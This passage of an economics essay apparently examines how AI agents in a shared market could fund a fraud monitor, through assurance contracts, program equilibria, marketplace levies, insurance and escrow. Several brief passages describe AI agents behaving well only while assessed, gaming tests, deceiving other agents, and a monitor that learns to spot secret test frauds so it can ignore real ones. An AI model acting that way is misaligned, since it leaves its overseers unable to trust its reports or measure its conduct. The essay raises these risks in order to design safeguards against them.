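Governments also choose whether to join treaties. *Voluntary Participation in the Design of Non-excludable Public Goods Provision Mechanisms* (Saijo and Yamato, 2001) gives the example of the Kyoto Protocol on greenhouse gases, which the United States announced in 2001 that it would not ratify. A legal duty to pay is not always enough either. Japanese law required households to pay a fee for public broadcasting, but many refused because they faced practically no punishment.

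### Where the theorem stops

The theorem assumes that agents know one another's preferences and resources, which is a lot to assume in a market of strangers. Saijo and Yamato leave open what would happen without this assumption. The proof also covers only some mechanisms that run once, as Forethought points out.

The theorem also assumes that anybody can produce the public good, which *Wireless Power Transfer with Information Asymmetry* (2019) identifies as the key assumption. If one agent refuses to join, the others can go ahead without it, so it loses very little by refusing. If only one organiser could provide the service, and it would cancel the service unless everyone joined, it could get every agent to join. A marketplace might be in this position if it alone had the transaction records that a fraud monitor needs. But agents would have to believe that it would turn down 2,960 credits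 because one agent had refused to pay 40.

People do not always behave as the theorem predicts. *Voluntary Participation and Spite* (Cason, Saijo and Yamato, 1999) reports an experiment in which paired subjects learned whether their partner had joined before deciding how much to contribute. American subjects behaved roughly as predicted. Japanese subjects were more likely to act spitefully in the early rounds, accepting a loss to hurt their partner. Their contributions later became more efficient than the Americans', even though each round brought a new partner. Spite makes staying out less profitable, but an agent that cares only about its own payoff would not act spitefully.

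### Services that come all or nothing

*Voluntary Participation and Provision of Public Goods in Large Finite Economies* notes that under many funding rules, a small change in the population changes the amount of the public good only slightly. A single departure therefore does little damage to the adjustable service, though it can end the fixed one.

The fixed service costs 3,000 credits and is worth 70 to each agent. If the agents that join split the cost equally, 43 members would each pay about 69.8 credits and gain 0.2. If one left, the other 42 would each have to pay 71.4, more than the service is worth to them, so they would cancel it. Every member is therefore pivotal, and none gains by leaving. The 57 agents outside have no reason to join because they already get the service for free.

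This equilibrium is efficient but very unequal. The service creates a net gain of 4,000 credits, of which the 43 members share 10 and the 57 free riders get 3,990. Equal shares among all 100 agents would be fairer but would not last, because any agent could leave without ending the service.

The members' tiny gain also makes the arrangement fragile. If joining cost each agent even 0.3 credits in computing or paperwork, none of the 43 would join. According to Saijo and Yamato, Dixit and Olson showed in 2000 that very small transaction costs could destroy the efficient outcome. There are also equilibria without the service, because if 41 or fewer agents have joined, one more cannot make it affordable.

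Nishimura and Shinohara (2007), in *A Voluntary Participation Game through a Unit-by-Unit Cost Share Mechanism*, extend the all-or-nothing logic to a good that comes in several units. Agents decide unit by unit whether to help pay, and the process continues to the next unit only if those that join cover the current unit's cost. Nishimura and Shinohara prove that this game has an efficient equilibrium.

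The organiser of the adjustable service could sell it in blocks of 100 credits. The last worthwhile block raises spending from 2,900 to 3,000 credits and is worth about 101.7 credits to all 100 agents combined. If one high-stakes agent stays out, the block is worth 100.3 credits to the other 99, still more than its price. If a second agent also stays out, its value to the rest falls below 100. The block is therefore worth buying only if all 99 contribute, which gives each of them a reason to pay.

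Blocks also limit the damage from some mistakes. If one of the 99 misses the deadline for the last block, the population loses a net gain of only 1.7 credits. An earlier failure loses more, because it also stops all the later blocks. Nishimura and Shinohara also assume that agents know one another's values and do not change their behaviour based on who joined for earlier blocks.

The Montreal Protocol grew in a similar way. The 1987 treaty restricted substances that damage the ozone layer, and conferences between 1990 and 1997 added further cuts. Each amendment took effect only after a set number of countries had ratified it.

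### Programs that read one another

In 2004, the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz proposed a game in which players submit programs instead of choosing actions. Each program reads the others' code and then chooses an action for its player. The programs form a program equilibrium if no player can gain by replacing only its own program.

In the running example, every principal could submit the same program, which pays its agent's Lindahl price if the other 99 programs are identical to it and pays nothing otherwise. When all 100 principals submit it, they fund the full 3,000 credits. If a high-stakes principal submits anything else, the other 99 programs pay nothing. Its best option is then to spend 40 credits on the service alone, which leaves it about 173 credits worse off. A low-stakes principal that refused would lose about 100. Under ordinary Lindahl pricing, the high-stakes principal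 would have gained 39.5 credits by staying out.

These programs avoid Saijo and Yamato's impossibility result because the other agents pay more when one more agent joins. If 99 agents submit suitable programs, they pay nothing until a hundredth agent does the same, and then they pay in full. A contract that takes effect only when everyone has signed uses the same condition.

Tennenholtz also proved a "folk theorem", which *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) states for any number of players. The theorem is that a program equilibrium can produce any feasible outcome in which each player does at least as well as it could if all the others tried to hurt it.

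That leaves far too many possible outcomes. In the example, 15 high-stakes agents could pay 200 credits each while the other 85 paid nothing. Or all 100 could pay 100 credits each, which would fund more than three times the efficient amount. Both are program equilibria, because any agent that refused would lose nearly all its protection. The agents would still have to agree on which program to submit, and each would prefer one under which it paid less.

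Paying nothing also remains an equilibrium for the fixed service, and spending 40 credits remains one for the adjustable service. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) proves for two players that every equilibrium in which players choose fixed actions survives when programs can read each other. The same reasoning applies to 100 players. If the other 99 programs ignore what they read, a program cannot influence them, so its best choice is the same as before.

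### More forgiving programs

A rule that requires identical code is fragile. If one principal's supplier adds a comment to the code or installs an update a day late, that principal's program no longer matches the others and nobody pays.

Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022), in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, study programs that examine what their opponent will do, regardless of how the opponent's code is written. One of these programs cooperates if it finds a mathematical proof, up to a set length, that its opponent will cooperate, and otherwise refuses. No opponent can exploit it, provided the proof system proves only true statements.

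Two programs of this kind will cooperate if they have enough room to search for a proof, even though each waits for proof that the other will cooperate. If there were a short enough proof that both cooperate, each program would find it and cooperate, so the statement would be true. By Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic, if a system can prove that a statement would be true if it were provable, the system can prove the statement itself. A proof that both cooperate therefore exists, and each program finds it and cooperates.

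The same logic makes a more trusting program fail. This program cooperates unless it can prove that the other will refuse. Two copies of it both refuse, because each finds a proof that the other will. An operator that gave every agent this rule to be generous could therefore end up with no money. Duclaux and colleagues also show that when a trusting program meets a suspicious one, the trusting one cooperates and is exploited.

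A program can run a copy of the other program to find out what it does, instead of searching for a proof. *Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) describes a program that cooperates immediately with a small probability and otherwise imitates what the other program does against it. The copy may in turn run a copy of the first program, but the chain eventually stops because each step has a chance of immediate cooperation.

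With three or more players, each program has to simulate several others, and new simulations can start faster than old ones finish. Cooper and colleagues solve this by giving all the programs the same sequence of random numbers, which limits how deep the simulations go. With 100 programs and a depth of three, a simple version would need about a million simulations, but storing and reusing the results could cut this to 300. Without shared random numbers, programs that rely on simulation cannot reach every outcome that the folk theorem allows.

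### Reading real AI agents

AI agents are much harder to read than these short programs. In *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving*, Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2025) explain that a neural network's behaviour depends on millions of numbers that mean nothing to another agent. They propose that agents write their strategies as ordinary code, which language models can interpret.

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, tested how well language models read such code. The models examined 239 strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma and predicted whether each would cooperate for ten rounds with a partner that always cooperated. The best model, o4-mini, was right 88 percent of the time when the strategies' names were hidden. At that accuracy, an agent checking 99 independent programs would judge all of them correctly about three times in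 a million, and it would need 99.3 percent accuracy to have an even chance of doing so. Newer models are probably more accurate, and a payment program could be simpler than most of these strategies.

Readable code did not reliably lead to cooperation either. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner had agents built on the model Kimi K2 write programs for two-player games and revise them after seeing their opponent's code. They calculated which types of agent would spread if the more successful ones multiplied. In the prisoner's dilemma, a population of cooperative agents was stable, but so was a population of deceptive ones. In a coin-collecting game, agents that cared only about their own score took over.

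Reading code helps only if the published program is the one that controls the payment. Duclaux and colleagues prove that if two players can each change what their program does without changing what the other sees, the possible outcomes are the same as in the original game. Testing an agent has the same weakness, because the agent may behave well on the test cases and differently elsewhere.

Principals could avoid this by publishing only a short program that holds the money and decides whether to pay, while keeping the rest of the agent secret. But if each program pays only when all the others do, the arrangement is an assurance contract that requires every signature, and one agent's failure to pay would stop all the payments. Reading code could help by distinguishing accidents from refusals. The programs could continue if one agent had crashed but stop if its code told it not to pay. A principal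 might then fake a crash to avoid paying.

Conditional promises can be made without code. *Voluntary Commitments Lead to Efficiency* points out, for example, that a legal contract binds each party on condition that the other is bound too. It also describes how shops' promises to match competitors' prices can help them all charge a monopoly price. AI agents able to make reliable promises to fund a fraud monitor could use the same methods to fix prices.

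### Agents that stop valuing the service

Forethought describes a problem that remains even if agents can read one another perfectly. Suppose an organiser can see what every agent values and offers each one a deal that the agent is certain to accept. An agent that expects this can gain by changing itself beforehand so that it no longer values the public good. It would then refuse any deal, so the organiser leaves it out and asks only the others to pay. Judged by its original values, the agent gains because it gets the public good for free. Every agent has the same incentive, so they all change themselves and nobody pays.

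Forethought discusses goods that people value for moral reasons, but a principal could do something similar with a safety service by editing its agent's instructions, as it might to lower its Lindahl price. Unlike someone who has stopped caring about a moral cause, the principal would still want the protection, because fraud would still cost it money.

To discourage this, the organiser could promise in advance to offer the deal to every agent that had ever valued the good, and to cancel it if any of them refused. An agent that had changed itself would then refuse and cause the deal to be cancelled, which its original self would not have wanted, so it has no reason to change. For a safety service, the organiser could require payment from every principal whose agents had handled payments in the previous year, whatever those agents now valued. But, as with fines, a principal might avoid paying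 by starting again under a new identity.

The organiser's promise works only if it comes first. Suppose that, before the organiser announces its terms, a high-stakes principal publishes a program that never pays. The other 99 can insist that everyone pay and get no shared service, or exempt that principal and lose about half a credit each at most. Exempting it is better for them, so a second principal has a reason to refuse too. With the fixed service, the first 57 principals to commit to refusing could all get it free, because the other 43 would still gain by paying 69.8 credits each. If a 58th also refused, there would be no service.

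Agents and organisers would therefore race to commit first. If an organiser committed to insisting on full participation, and an agent that did not yet know this committed to refusing, neither could back down and the service would fail. Forethought suspects this problem may have no solution, which is one reason it favours taxation.

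## Levies as a condition of access

An agent that refuses to join a voluntary scheme keeps its money and loses almost none of the protection. Under a levy, an agent must pay to get something it needs, such as a place to trade, and loses access if it refuses. A private marketplace can enforce this without a government by turning away agents that do not pay. However, it cannot charge more than agents would lose by leaving, and if they would lose too much to leave, the marketplace has much of the power of a government.

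### A fee on every sale

A marketplace could collect the money by deducting a fee from each sale, a payment protocol could deduct one from each transfer, and an insurer could add the cost of monitoring to its premiums. Suppose each of the 100 agents in the running example sells services worth 10,000 credits a month on one marketplace. Total sales are 1 million credits, so a fee of 0.3 percent raises the 3,000 credits that the adjustable service needs.

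Each agent pays a fee of 30 credits a month. An agent that makes a 1 percent profit on its sales would lose 100 credits if it lost access, so it pays. The marketplace does not need to know how much the agent values the service. It also collects the same fee from generous and selfish models, whereas voluntary contributions varied widely with the model and its instructions.

The fee prevents some worthwhile sales. If a buyer and a seller would together gain 2 credits from a sale priced at 1,000, a 3-credit fee makes the sale pointless. Agents that resell data or computing time at very thin margins would lose the most business.

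### When agents can leave

A rival marketplace could open without the levy. If the fraud monitor protects agents wherever they trade, an agent that moves saves 30 credits and loses at most 0.4 credits' worth of protection. Agents therefore have reason to stay and pay the levy only while the original marketplace is worth more to them than the rival by at least 0.3 percent of their sales.

Much of a marketplace's value comes from the other traders on it. Suppose an agent can use only one marketplace, sells in proportion to the number of other agents there, and earns 1 percent on its sales. With all 99 others present, it keeps 70 credits a month after the fee, and it would earn nothing by moving to an empty marketplace. If 45 of the others have already moved, it earns about 38 credits by staying and 45 by moving. Once just over 40 have moved, everyone else gains by following. A company that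 owned half the agents could start this move by itself.

Marketplaces that charge a levy may find AI agents harder to keep than human traders. Software can list the same service on two marketplaces and complete each sale on the cheaper one. Two agents can also meet on the marketplace that charges the levy and settle their payment elsewhere. To keep their business, the marketplace would have to offer something they could not take with them, such as dispute resolution or a record of past sales. Rules that let agents carry their reputations between marketplaces would help competition but make the levy easier to avoid.

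The departure of some agents can also prompt others to leave. If agents responsible for half the sales left, the marketplace would have to double its fee to 0.6 percent to raise the same sum, which would give the remaining agents more reason to go.

### Charging per head, by sales or by risk

A monthly charge of 30 credits per agent is the simplest levy, but it drives away small traders. An agent that sells 1,000 credits' worth of services a month at a 1 percent profit earns only 10 credits, so it would leave. A principal with ten agents could also merge them into one and pay a single charge.

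A levy on sales avoids both problems. It can also match payments to stakes if agents with more to lose sell more. Suppose low-stakes agents (a = 20) each sell about 6,667 credits' worth a month and high-stakes agents (a = 40) sell twice as much. At 0.3 percent, they pay 20 and 40 credits, the same as their Lindahl prices, without having to report how much they value the protection. An agent that made few sales but held sensitive medical records, however, would pay little relative to its stakes.

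Neither levy rewards careful behaviour. Suppose 10 of the 100 agents run without a sandbox and cause half of the expected fraud losses. A levy proportional to risk would charge each of them 150 credits a month and each of the other 90 about 17. An agent that installed a sandbox would save about 133 credits a month, which might easily cover the sandbox's cost.

A levy based on risk would give the riskiest agents the strongest reason to leave. An agent that earned 100 credits a month from the marketplace would leave if the levy were 150. This would protect the population if the agent shut down, but not if it moved to an unmonitored marketplace and kept passing malicious text to its old partners. Somebody would also have to measure each agent's risk, and an agent could choose to behave well only while it was being assessed.

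### Who sets the rate

If every agent pays an equal share of the budget, agents will disagree about how large it should be. An agent that pays a hundredth of total spending G wants the amount that maximises

aᵢ ln G − G/100, which is G = 100aᵢ

Low-stakes agents therefore vote for 2,000 credits and high-stakes agents for 4,000, while the efficient amount is 3,000. With 50 agents on each side, the vote ties, and one more agent on either side would decide it.

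Both results fall only slightly short of the possible gain of almost 10,000 credits. Compared with spending the efficient amount, the population loses about 216 credits by spending 2,000 and about 137 by spending 4,000. Majority voting leads to larger losses when a few agents hold most of the stakes. If 90 agents had a = 10 and the other 10 had a = 210, the efficient amount would still be 3,000, but the majority would choose 1,000, and the population would lose about 1,300 credits.

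The disagreement disappears if each agent's share of the levy is proportional to its stakes. When high-stakes agents pay twice as much as low-stakes agents, all 100 vote for 3,000 credits. A levy on sales could therefore make payments fairer and agreement easier, as long as an agent's sales are roughly proportional to its stakes.

If access were worth 100 credits a month to each agent, a profit-seeking marketplace that set the levy rate itself could charge almost that much and keep whatever it did not spend on safety. It would also have little reason to fund a monitor that protected its rivals' customers too. Agents would therefore need some control over both the rate and the spending. But one vote per agent would reward principals for running more agents, and one vote per credit paid would give the largest principals control.

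### Zcash's share of new coins

Zcash, a cryptocurrency designed for private payments, has used a built-in levy since it began in 2016. The network creates new coins to reward miners, whose computers add blocks of transactions to its ledger. For most of its history, 20 percent of the new coins have gone to recipients other than miners. Blockworks, a cryptocurrency news and data company, records that the founders received this share at first. Later, two development organisations received 7 and 5 percent of the new coins, and a grants programme received 8 percent.

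Zcash's software sets aside part of each mining reward, mainly to pay for developing and promoting the currency. If a miner kept the whole reward, other computers on the network would reject its block. Miners receive fewer coins as a result, and holders bear part of the cost because new coins dilute the value of theirs. A network of AI agents with its own currency could fund monitoring in the same way.

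In *Community and Coinholder Funding Model*, Swihart (2025) warned that the funding would stop in November 2025 if nobody acted. The proposal assigned 8 percent of new coins to community grants and 12 percent to a fund that coin holders control. According to ZecHub's *Coinholder-Directed Retroactive Grants*, it took effect in November 2025 and will last until 2028. Coin holders vote on grants every three months. A grant needs a majority, with at least 420,000 coins voted, which is 2 percent of all the coins that will ever exist.

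In November 2026, Zcash users voted on what to do with the 8 percent. Zcash Foundation's *ZCAP Polling Results* (2026) gives the votes of 146 of the 202 members of an advisory panel.

| Proposal | Support | Oppose |
|---|---|---|
| End the grants programme | 20.0% | 73.8% |
| Redirect the 8 percent to a development and legal defence fund | 54.1% | 34.9% |
| Rename the programme and focus it on adoption | 44.8% | 42.1% |
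| Keep the current arrangement | 59.6% | 30.8% |

Members could support more than one proposal, and majorities backed both redirecting the money and leaving it where it was. Another panel, with 23 voters, voted 20 to 2 for the current arrangement and split 11 to 11 on redirecting the money. An organiser said in *NU7.1 Polling Results* (2026) that a runoff might follow if several proposals had broad support, and that developers and miners would act on any "rough consensus".

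Shielded Labs' *Governance Overview* describes the polls as advisory and says that five organisations will assess whether a consensus exists. No fixed number of votes decides the outcome, and a change takes effect only when participants adopt the new software. Swihart's proposal likewise notes that nothing forces developers to implement it or operators to run it.

The levy expires unless enough participants agree to renew it, which gives people who dislike it a regular chance to end it. Between renewals, changing the levy requires a consensus, which favors the existing rule. An agent marketplace could copy this by fixing its fee for a year at a time, but a failed renewal would leave the monitor without income.

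### Groups that bind their own members

Agents could also agree to make payment compulsory. In *Institution Formation in Public Goods Games*, Kosfeld, Okada and Riedl (2009) tested whether people would do this when anyone who refused could still benefit. The main experiment had 164 participants in groups of four that stayed together for 20 rounds.

Every player started each round with 20 points. Players first said whether they were willing to join an organisation whose members had to put all their points into a common pool. They then learned how many others were willing, and the organisation formed only if all the volunteers approved it. Members shared its running cost of 2 points, and outsiders contributed whatever they liked. Each point in the pool returned 0.4 points to every player in one version of the game and 0.65 in the other. Control groups could not form an organisation.

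If outsiders give nothing, a member of an organisation with s members earns

0.4 × 20 × s − 2/s

in the first version. Three members therefore earn about 23.3 points each, more than the 20 they would have if nobody contributed, while the outsider earns 44. If all four join, each earns 31.5. Purely selfish players should approve an organisation of three, because rejecting it costs each of them 3.3 points. With the higher return, even two members gain by forming one.

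| | Return of 0.4 | Return of 0.65 |
|---|---|---|
| Proposed organisations that went ahead | 43% | 61% |
| Of those, organisations with all four players | 83% | 68% |
| Approval rate with three volunteers | 23% | 37% |
| Approval rate with four volunteers | 69% | 91% |
| Average contribution with the option to organise | 10.6 | 14.1 |
| Average contribution in control groups | 5.0 | 12.4 |

When the return was low, the option to organise raised contributions to more than twice their level without it. In the last round at that return, contributions averaged 11 points with the option and 0.7 without it. With the higher return, the overall difference could be due to chance.

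Players usually refused to bind themselves while someone else stayed free. Kosfeld and colleagues attribute this to a dislike of unequal payoffs. Players who refuse give up more when the pool is more productive, which fits the higher approval rates in the second version. A failed attempt to form an organisation may also lower contributions. With the higher return, groups that did not form one gave an average of 8.5 points, compared with 12.4 in the control groups, although the evidence for this difference is weak.

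In the running example, 43 agents could pay for the fixed service while the other 57 used it for free. Selfish agents might accept this, but agents that behaved like the people in this experiment would probably reject it. A marketplace levy avoids this problem because everyone who trades there pays. The experiment is less informative about how 100 agents would create such a levy, since they could not expect unanimous approval. Also, because the software collected members' contributions automatically, the experiment tested only whether people would agree to compulsory payments.

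### Nuclear inspections as a condition of insurance

US nuclear operators have kept a shared safety body running for decades, partly because their insurer expects them to belong to it. They created the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island. Operators paid according to how many reactors they owned. INPO's 2010 budget was $99 million, or about $950,000 for each of the country's 104 reactors. The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling studied INPO as a possible model for the oil industry.

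INPO inspected every site every two years with teams of about 20, many of them employees of other operators. It graded each site from 1 to 5 and revealed the grades to all the operators' chief executives at a private meeting. An executive whose site received a 4 had to explain the result on the spot.

Operators insure their plants through Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, a company they own jointly. It requires them to be active members of INPO or show equivalent oversight. At the time of the commission's account, no operator had ever left INPO, and the insurer's board would probably have considered cancelling the cover of one that did. The insurer also charged less for sites with good grades, so operators paid for insurance according to risk, while they paid for inspections at a flat rate per reactor.

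INPO could also draw on the government's power. It met with the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the federal regulator, four times a year and reported serious problems at particular plants. Starting in 1984, its inspectors found persistent failings at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, including workers asleep on the job. The regulator ordered the plant to shut down, INPO's panel condemned the owner's recovery plan, and several executives lost their jobs.

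Emergency shutdowns became much less common over the following decades, though INPO was only one of several causes. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, has questioned whether a body paid by the industry can judge it impartially. The National Commission considered industry inspections a supplement to government regulation. As an example of what can happen without such regulation, it cited the US financial regulator's decision in 2004 to let large investment banks assess their own risks under a voluntary programme. Four years later, after the banks had misjudged the housing market, the regulator's chairman ended the programme and called it "fundamentally flawed".

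The nuclear power industry is also unusually easy to organise. Only 26 companies ran the reactors, and each company needed a federal licence and could not move its plants. An accident at one plant could turn the public against the whole industry. By contrast, an AI agent can move to another marketplace in seconds, and its principal may be anonymous.

Insurance could work as an entry requirement for some AI markets. Transformer's *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure* describes small AI companies that buy insurance to win corporate customers and must install the safeguards insurers demand. This requires no law as long as customers insist on insurance, but they may not when the harm falls on others. AI Frontiers' *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* points out that an AI system could attack a company that was neither its developer nor its user. It proposes car insurance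 as a better model, since nearly every US state makes cover compulsory and the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety tests cars.

*Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024) recommends compulsory insurance for the developers of the most advanced AI models. A company cannot pay damages greater than its assets, so the threat of a lawsuit may not make it careful enough. Developers that underestimate the risks are also likely to grow fastest, and a premium would make them pay for those risks in advance.

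Insurers also have a free-riding problem, because if one pays for safety research, its competitors benefit without paying. Trout expects catastrophic AI risks to be so large that insurers would have to pool their money. Pooling would remove this competition and give them a reason to fund research, inspections and better standards. The prediction rests on the nuclear precedent and economic theory. Insurers would also need to estimate risks with very little data, and Transformer notes that good risk models for frontier AI do not yet exist.

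### Protocol taxes and deployers' bonds

Some 2026 proposals would build payments into the networks that AI agents use. *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (Ruan, 2026) describes NetX, a blockchain network with its own currency. Agents would deposit tokens, which the network could confiscate from any agent that broke its rules. Agents would also pay a progressive tax, intended to stop any of them from gaining a monopoly. The aim is to build safety into the network so that careful agents do not bear extra costs that their rivals avoid. Ruan illustrates the design with a hypothetical case of cross-border financial settlement.

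A progressive levy would give agents a reason to split their business. Suppose a marketplace charged 0.2 percent on the first 10,000 credits of monthly sales and 0.6 percent on the rest. An agent with sales of 20,000 credits would pay 80 credits, but two agents with sales of 10,000 each would pay only 40 in total. A flat percentage avoids this because splitting the sales doesn't change the total levy.

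*Resourced Authority* (Chandra, Gujar and Ghalme, 2026) proposes that the company deploying an agent post a bond that it can lose if the agent causes harm. People affected by the agent would pay to support or oppose its continued operation. The system would count their payments with the quadratic funding formula, so five supporters who gave 4 units each would outweigh one objector who gave 36. If support were high enough, the agent would receive a licence for a limited amount of computing power. An outside safety assessment would set the maximum, and the chips would enforce it.

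A bond deters harm but raises little money for monitoring, because the company gets it back if nothing goes wrong. If each of the 100 agents in the running example posted 1,000 credits, and the deposits earned 5 percent a year, the income would be about 417 credits a month, roughly a seventh of what the adjustable service needs. A market could use a levy to pay for monitoring and bonds to deter the harm that monitoring is meant to detect.

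Chandra, Gujar and Ghalme acknowledge that a commercial platform may have no reason to adopt a system that lets outsiders stop its agents. They suggest that regulators could require it or cooperatives could choose it, and they propose limiting the legal liability of companies that follow the rules. They exclude agents capable of catastrophic or irreversible harm. The main unsolved problem is that an agent might manipulate the people who vote on it. A vote on the rate of a safety levy would have the same weakness, since agents could campaign for a lower rate or a less effective monitor.

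### Government taxes and private gatekeepers

Forethought prefers taxation to voluntary contracts because only governments have funded public goods on a large scale. It wants power to be widely shared, but not among millions of independent communities that nobody can compel to contribute. It also recognises that, even in a democracy, taxation may make members of a minority pay for things they do not care about while the public goods they want go unfunded.

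The argument for taxation concerns goods that people value for moral reasons, which nobody can withhold from people who do not pay. It is weaker for agent safety, because a marketplace can withhold access to trade even if it can't withhold the protection. But a private levy works only if members would lose a lot by leaving, and that gives the marketplace power over them. It could overcharge them or expel the agents of a principal that complained. If every agent needed the marketplace, it would effectively be a central authority.

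Competition would limit this power but also reduce the funding. Suppose the 100 agents traded on ten marketplaces, each with five low-stakes and five high-stakes agents. If each operator considered only the benefit to its own members, the ten would spend 300 credits in total and achieve about 58 percent of the possible gain, far more than agents would achieve acting alone. But each operator could attract traders by dropping its levy and relying on the other nine to fund safety. The operators could agree on a common rate, but they would then act as a single gatekeeper, and the agreement might break competition law. The National Commission noted a similar concern among oil companies, which wanted assurances that cooperating on safety would not expose them to antitrust claims.

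A government could instead require every principal to pay into an approved safety fund and let each choose the fund, as drivers choose a car insurer. A principal could then leave a badly run fund, but it could not avoid paying by moving its agents to a marketplace that charges no levy. Principals are also easier to tax than agents, because a company with staff and customers cannot change countries as quickly as software can change marketplaces.

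Funding would still depend on how many governments were involved. If five governments each taxed a fifth of the principals and considered only the benefit to its own taxpayers, they would spend 600 credits in total and achieve about 76 percent of the possible gain. With 20 governments, total spending would fall to 150 credits. To reach 3,000 credits, the governments would need an agreement, and each would be tempted to let the others pay. An elected government answers to its own taxpayers, which a marketplace's owner need not do. But if it also taxed foreign principals whose agents traded in the country, those principals would have no vote on the rate.

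## Holding the money, checking the work and counting the payers

A government that collects a tax to pay for a fraud monitor also holds the money until payment is due, checks the contractor's work and knows who its taxpayers are. A fund without a central authority has to do these jobs in other ways. A program can hold and release the money, although thieves have often found faults in such programs. But no program can determine by itself whether the monitor works or whether two agents have the same owner.

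### Escrow by a program

*ERC-8183* (Crapis, Lim and colleagues, 2026) proposes a standard way for AI agents to hire each other through a program on the Ethereum blockchain. Each job has a client, a provider and an evaluator. The client deposits the agreed price in the program. The provider does the work and submits a reference to it, and the evaluator then approves or rejects it. Approval releases the money to the provider, and rejection returns it to the client. If the deadline passes without a decision, anyone can trigger a refund. The standard is still a draft, but *ERC-8183 Explained* (Noda, 2026) reports that it was in use on three networks within six weeks.

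The client can be a program, so a group of agents could use this system to buy a shared service. Suppose the 100 agents in the running example each deposit 30 credits in a pledge program that runs an assurance contract. If the contract succeeds, the program becomes the client and hires the monitor for 3,000 credits. If the evaluator then rejects the work, the escrow would return all 3,000 credits to the pledge program, so the program also needs a rule for dividing the refund.

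An evaluator that never responds harms the provider, because the client gets its money back even if the work was good. Shorter jobs would limit the damage. If the agents hired the monitor for four one-week jobs at 750 credits each, the monitor would risk at most a week's pay, and a thief could take at most that much from the escrow.

The sample code published with the draft lets an administrator replace the program, or raise the platform's fee to 100 percent after the client has paid and so take the provider's entire payment. The code also omits a check, required by the draft, that should block a deposit if the price has changed since the client agreed to it. A provider could therefore raise the price just before the deposit, up to the amount the client had authorised the program to withdraw.

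### When the program has a fault

A coding error can make a program pay out money it should have kept. In October 2026, according to the blockchain security company SlowMist, a lending program counted a scheduled repayment as received when the date changed, although no money had arrived. This let an attacker borrow about $1 million a second time. A pledge program with a similar fault could count contributions it never received and hire a monitor it could not afford.

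A program can also lose money by acting on false information. White's *Hydration exploited for $2.23 million* describes an attacker who forged a price report, causing a lending program to value a small amount of collateral at billions of dollars. The attacker then borrowed against that collateral. A safety fund that paid its monitor based on outside reports would be vulnerable to the same kind of forgery.

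Somebody has to be able to change a program to repair it, but that person could also use the power to steal. Tornado Cash, a service that hides where cryptocurrency payments come from, avoids this risk because nobody can change its programs. On 6 December 2026, the Ethereum Foundation warned that part of the cryptography behind the service was no longer safe. White explains in *Assume it's cooked* that nobody could patch the flaw, so the foundation could only advise users to withdraw their money. The service held about $491 million at the time. Abrams (2026) reports in *Ethereum Foundation says widely used cryptography is weak* that Ethereum itself and ordinary wallets were not affected.

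A safety fund could compromise by letting an administrator change the program only after 30 days' notice, which would give agents time to withdraw their money if they distrusted the change. But a thief who found a fault in the program could exploit it throughout those 30 days. The fund could reduce this risk by letting the administrator freeze payments immediately, though a dishonest administrator could then stop the monitor's pay.

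Funds that keep money for years are more exposed to attack. CertiK, another security company, found that a growing share of the programs attacked in the first half of 2026 were more than a year old. An endowment large enough to pay for the adjustable service would hold about a million credits, making it a much more attractive target than a fund holding one month's budget of 3,000.

Recovering stolen money usually depends on people outside the program. After a fault cost the trading service Near Intents about $3.8 million, its operators announced that they had identified the attacker, who returned everything the next day and admitted being "in the wrong" (White, *Near Intents exploited for $3.8 million, recovers all assets*).

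### Several key-holders

The agents could instead keep the money in an account that needs approval from several key-holders, such as three out of five companies. If each company has an independent 1 percent chance of losing control of its key in a given year, the chance that a thief gets at least three keys that year is about 1 in 100,000.

That figure is far too optimistic if the companies share a weakness. Suppose all five use the same brand of security device, and there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that it has a serious flaw. That risk alone makes theft about 100 times as likely as first calculated. Fortune (2026) describes such a flaw in Coldcard devices, which store the keys to bitcoin wallets. Attackers worked out how the devices generated recovery phrases, guessed many phrases on their own computers and stole from the wallets these opened.

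Requiring more signatures doesn't always help. The exchange service Chainflip divided its key among 150 operators, required 100 of them to approve each payment, and replaced the key every three days. A thief still took about $12 million with a valid signature, according to White's *Chainflip loses $12 million to apparent key compromise*. Chainflip said it had found out how the key was exposed but did not publish an explanation.

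Stolen keys and other failures of access control have recently cost more than faulty code. The Defiant (2026) reports that the security company Blockaid attributed 74 percent of the money stolen in the first half of 2026 to such failures, although Unchained notes that faulty code caused more incidents. In two of the four largest thefts, attackers used LinkedIn to deceive people who held keys to shared accounts, according to The Block's *Crypto hacks hit record high in H1 2026* (2026). In November, 11 wallet breaches accounted for $207.6 million of the $268.2 million in losses that CertiK recorded (Rivas, 2026, *11 Crypto Wallet Breaches Cost $208 Million in November*).

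AI agents could hold the keys instead of people, but if they all ran on the same model, one deceptive message might fool them all. A mix of people, companies and agents running different models would be safer. For a monthly budget of 3,000 credits, an ordinary bank or law firm might be safer still, since its customers could sue it if the money disappeared.

### Checking that the monitor works

Once the money is in escrow, the fund needs a way to determine when to release it. A program can confirm that a monitor submitted a report, but not that the monitor looked for fraud before writing it. The simplest solution is an attestation, a signed statement from an evaluator that the work was done. The evaluator can attach a digital fingerprint of the evidence, so that any later change to it can be detected.

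Crapis and colleagues also allow the evaluator to be a program, which could check a zero-knowledge proof. Such a proof shows mathematically that a statement is true without revealing the private information behind it. A monitor could use one to prove that it ran a particular fraud detector on a particular list of transactions without publishing the transactions. The proof would not show that the detector was any good or that the list was complete. CryptoSlate notes that there is no settled standard yet for verifying agents' work, whether by proofs, secure hardware or deposits.

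Inspectors can test the monitor by sending fake frauds through the market. Suppose they send 20 and require the monitor to catch at least 16. A monitor that catches 90 percent of frauds passes about 96 percent of the time, while one that catches half passes less than 1 percent of the time. The inspectors have to vary the fake frauds and keep them secret, or a monitor could learn to recognise the tests and ignore real frauds.

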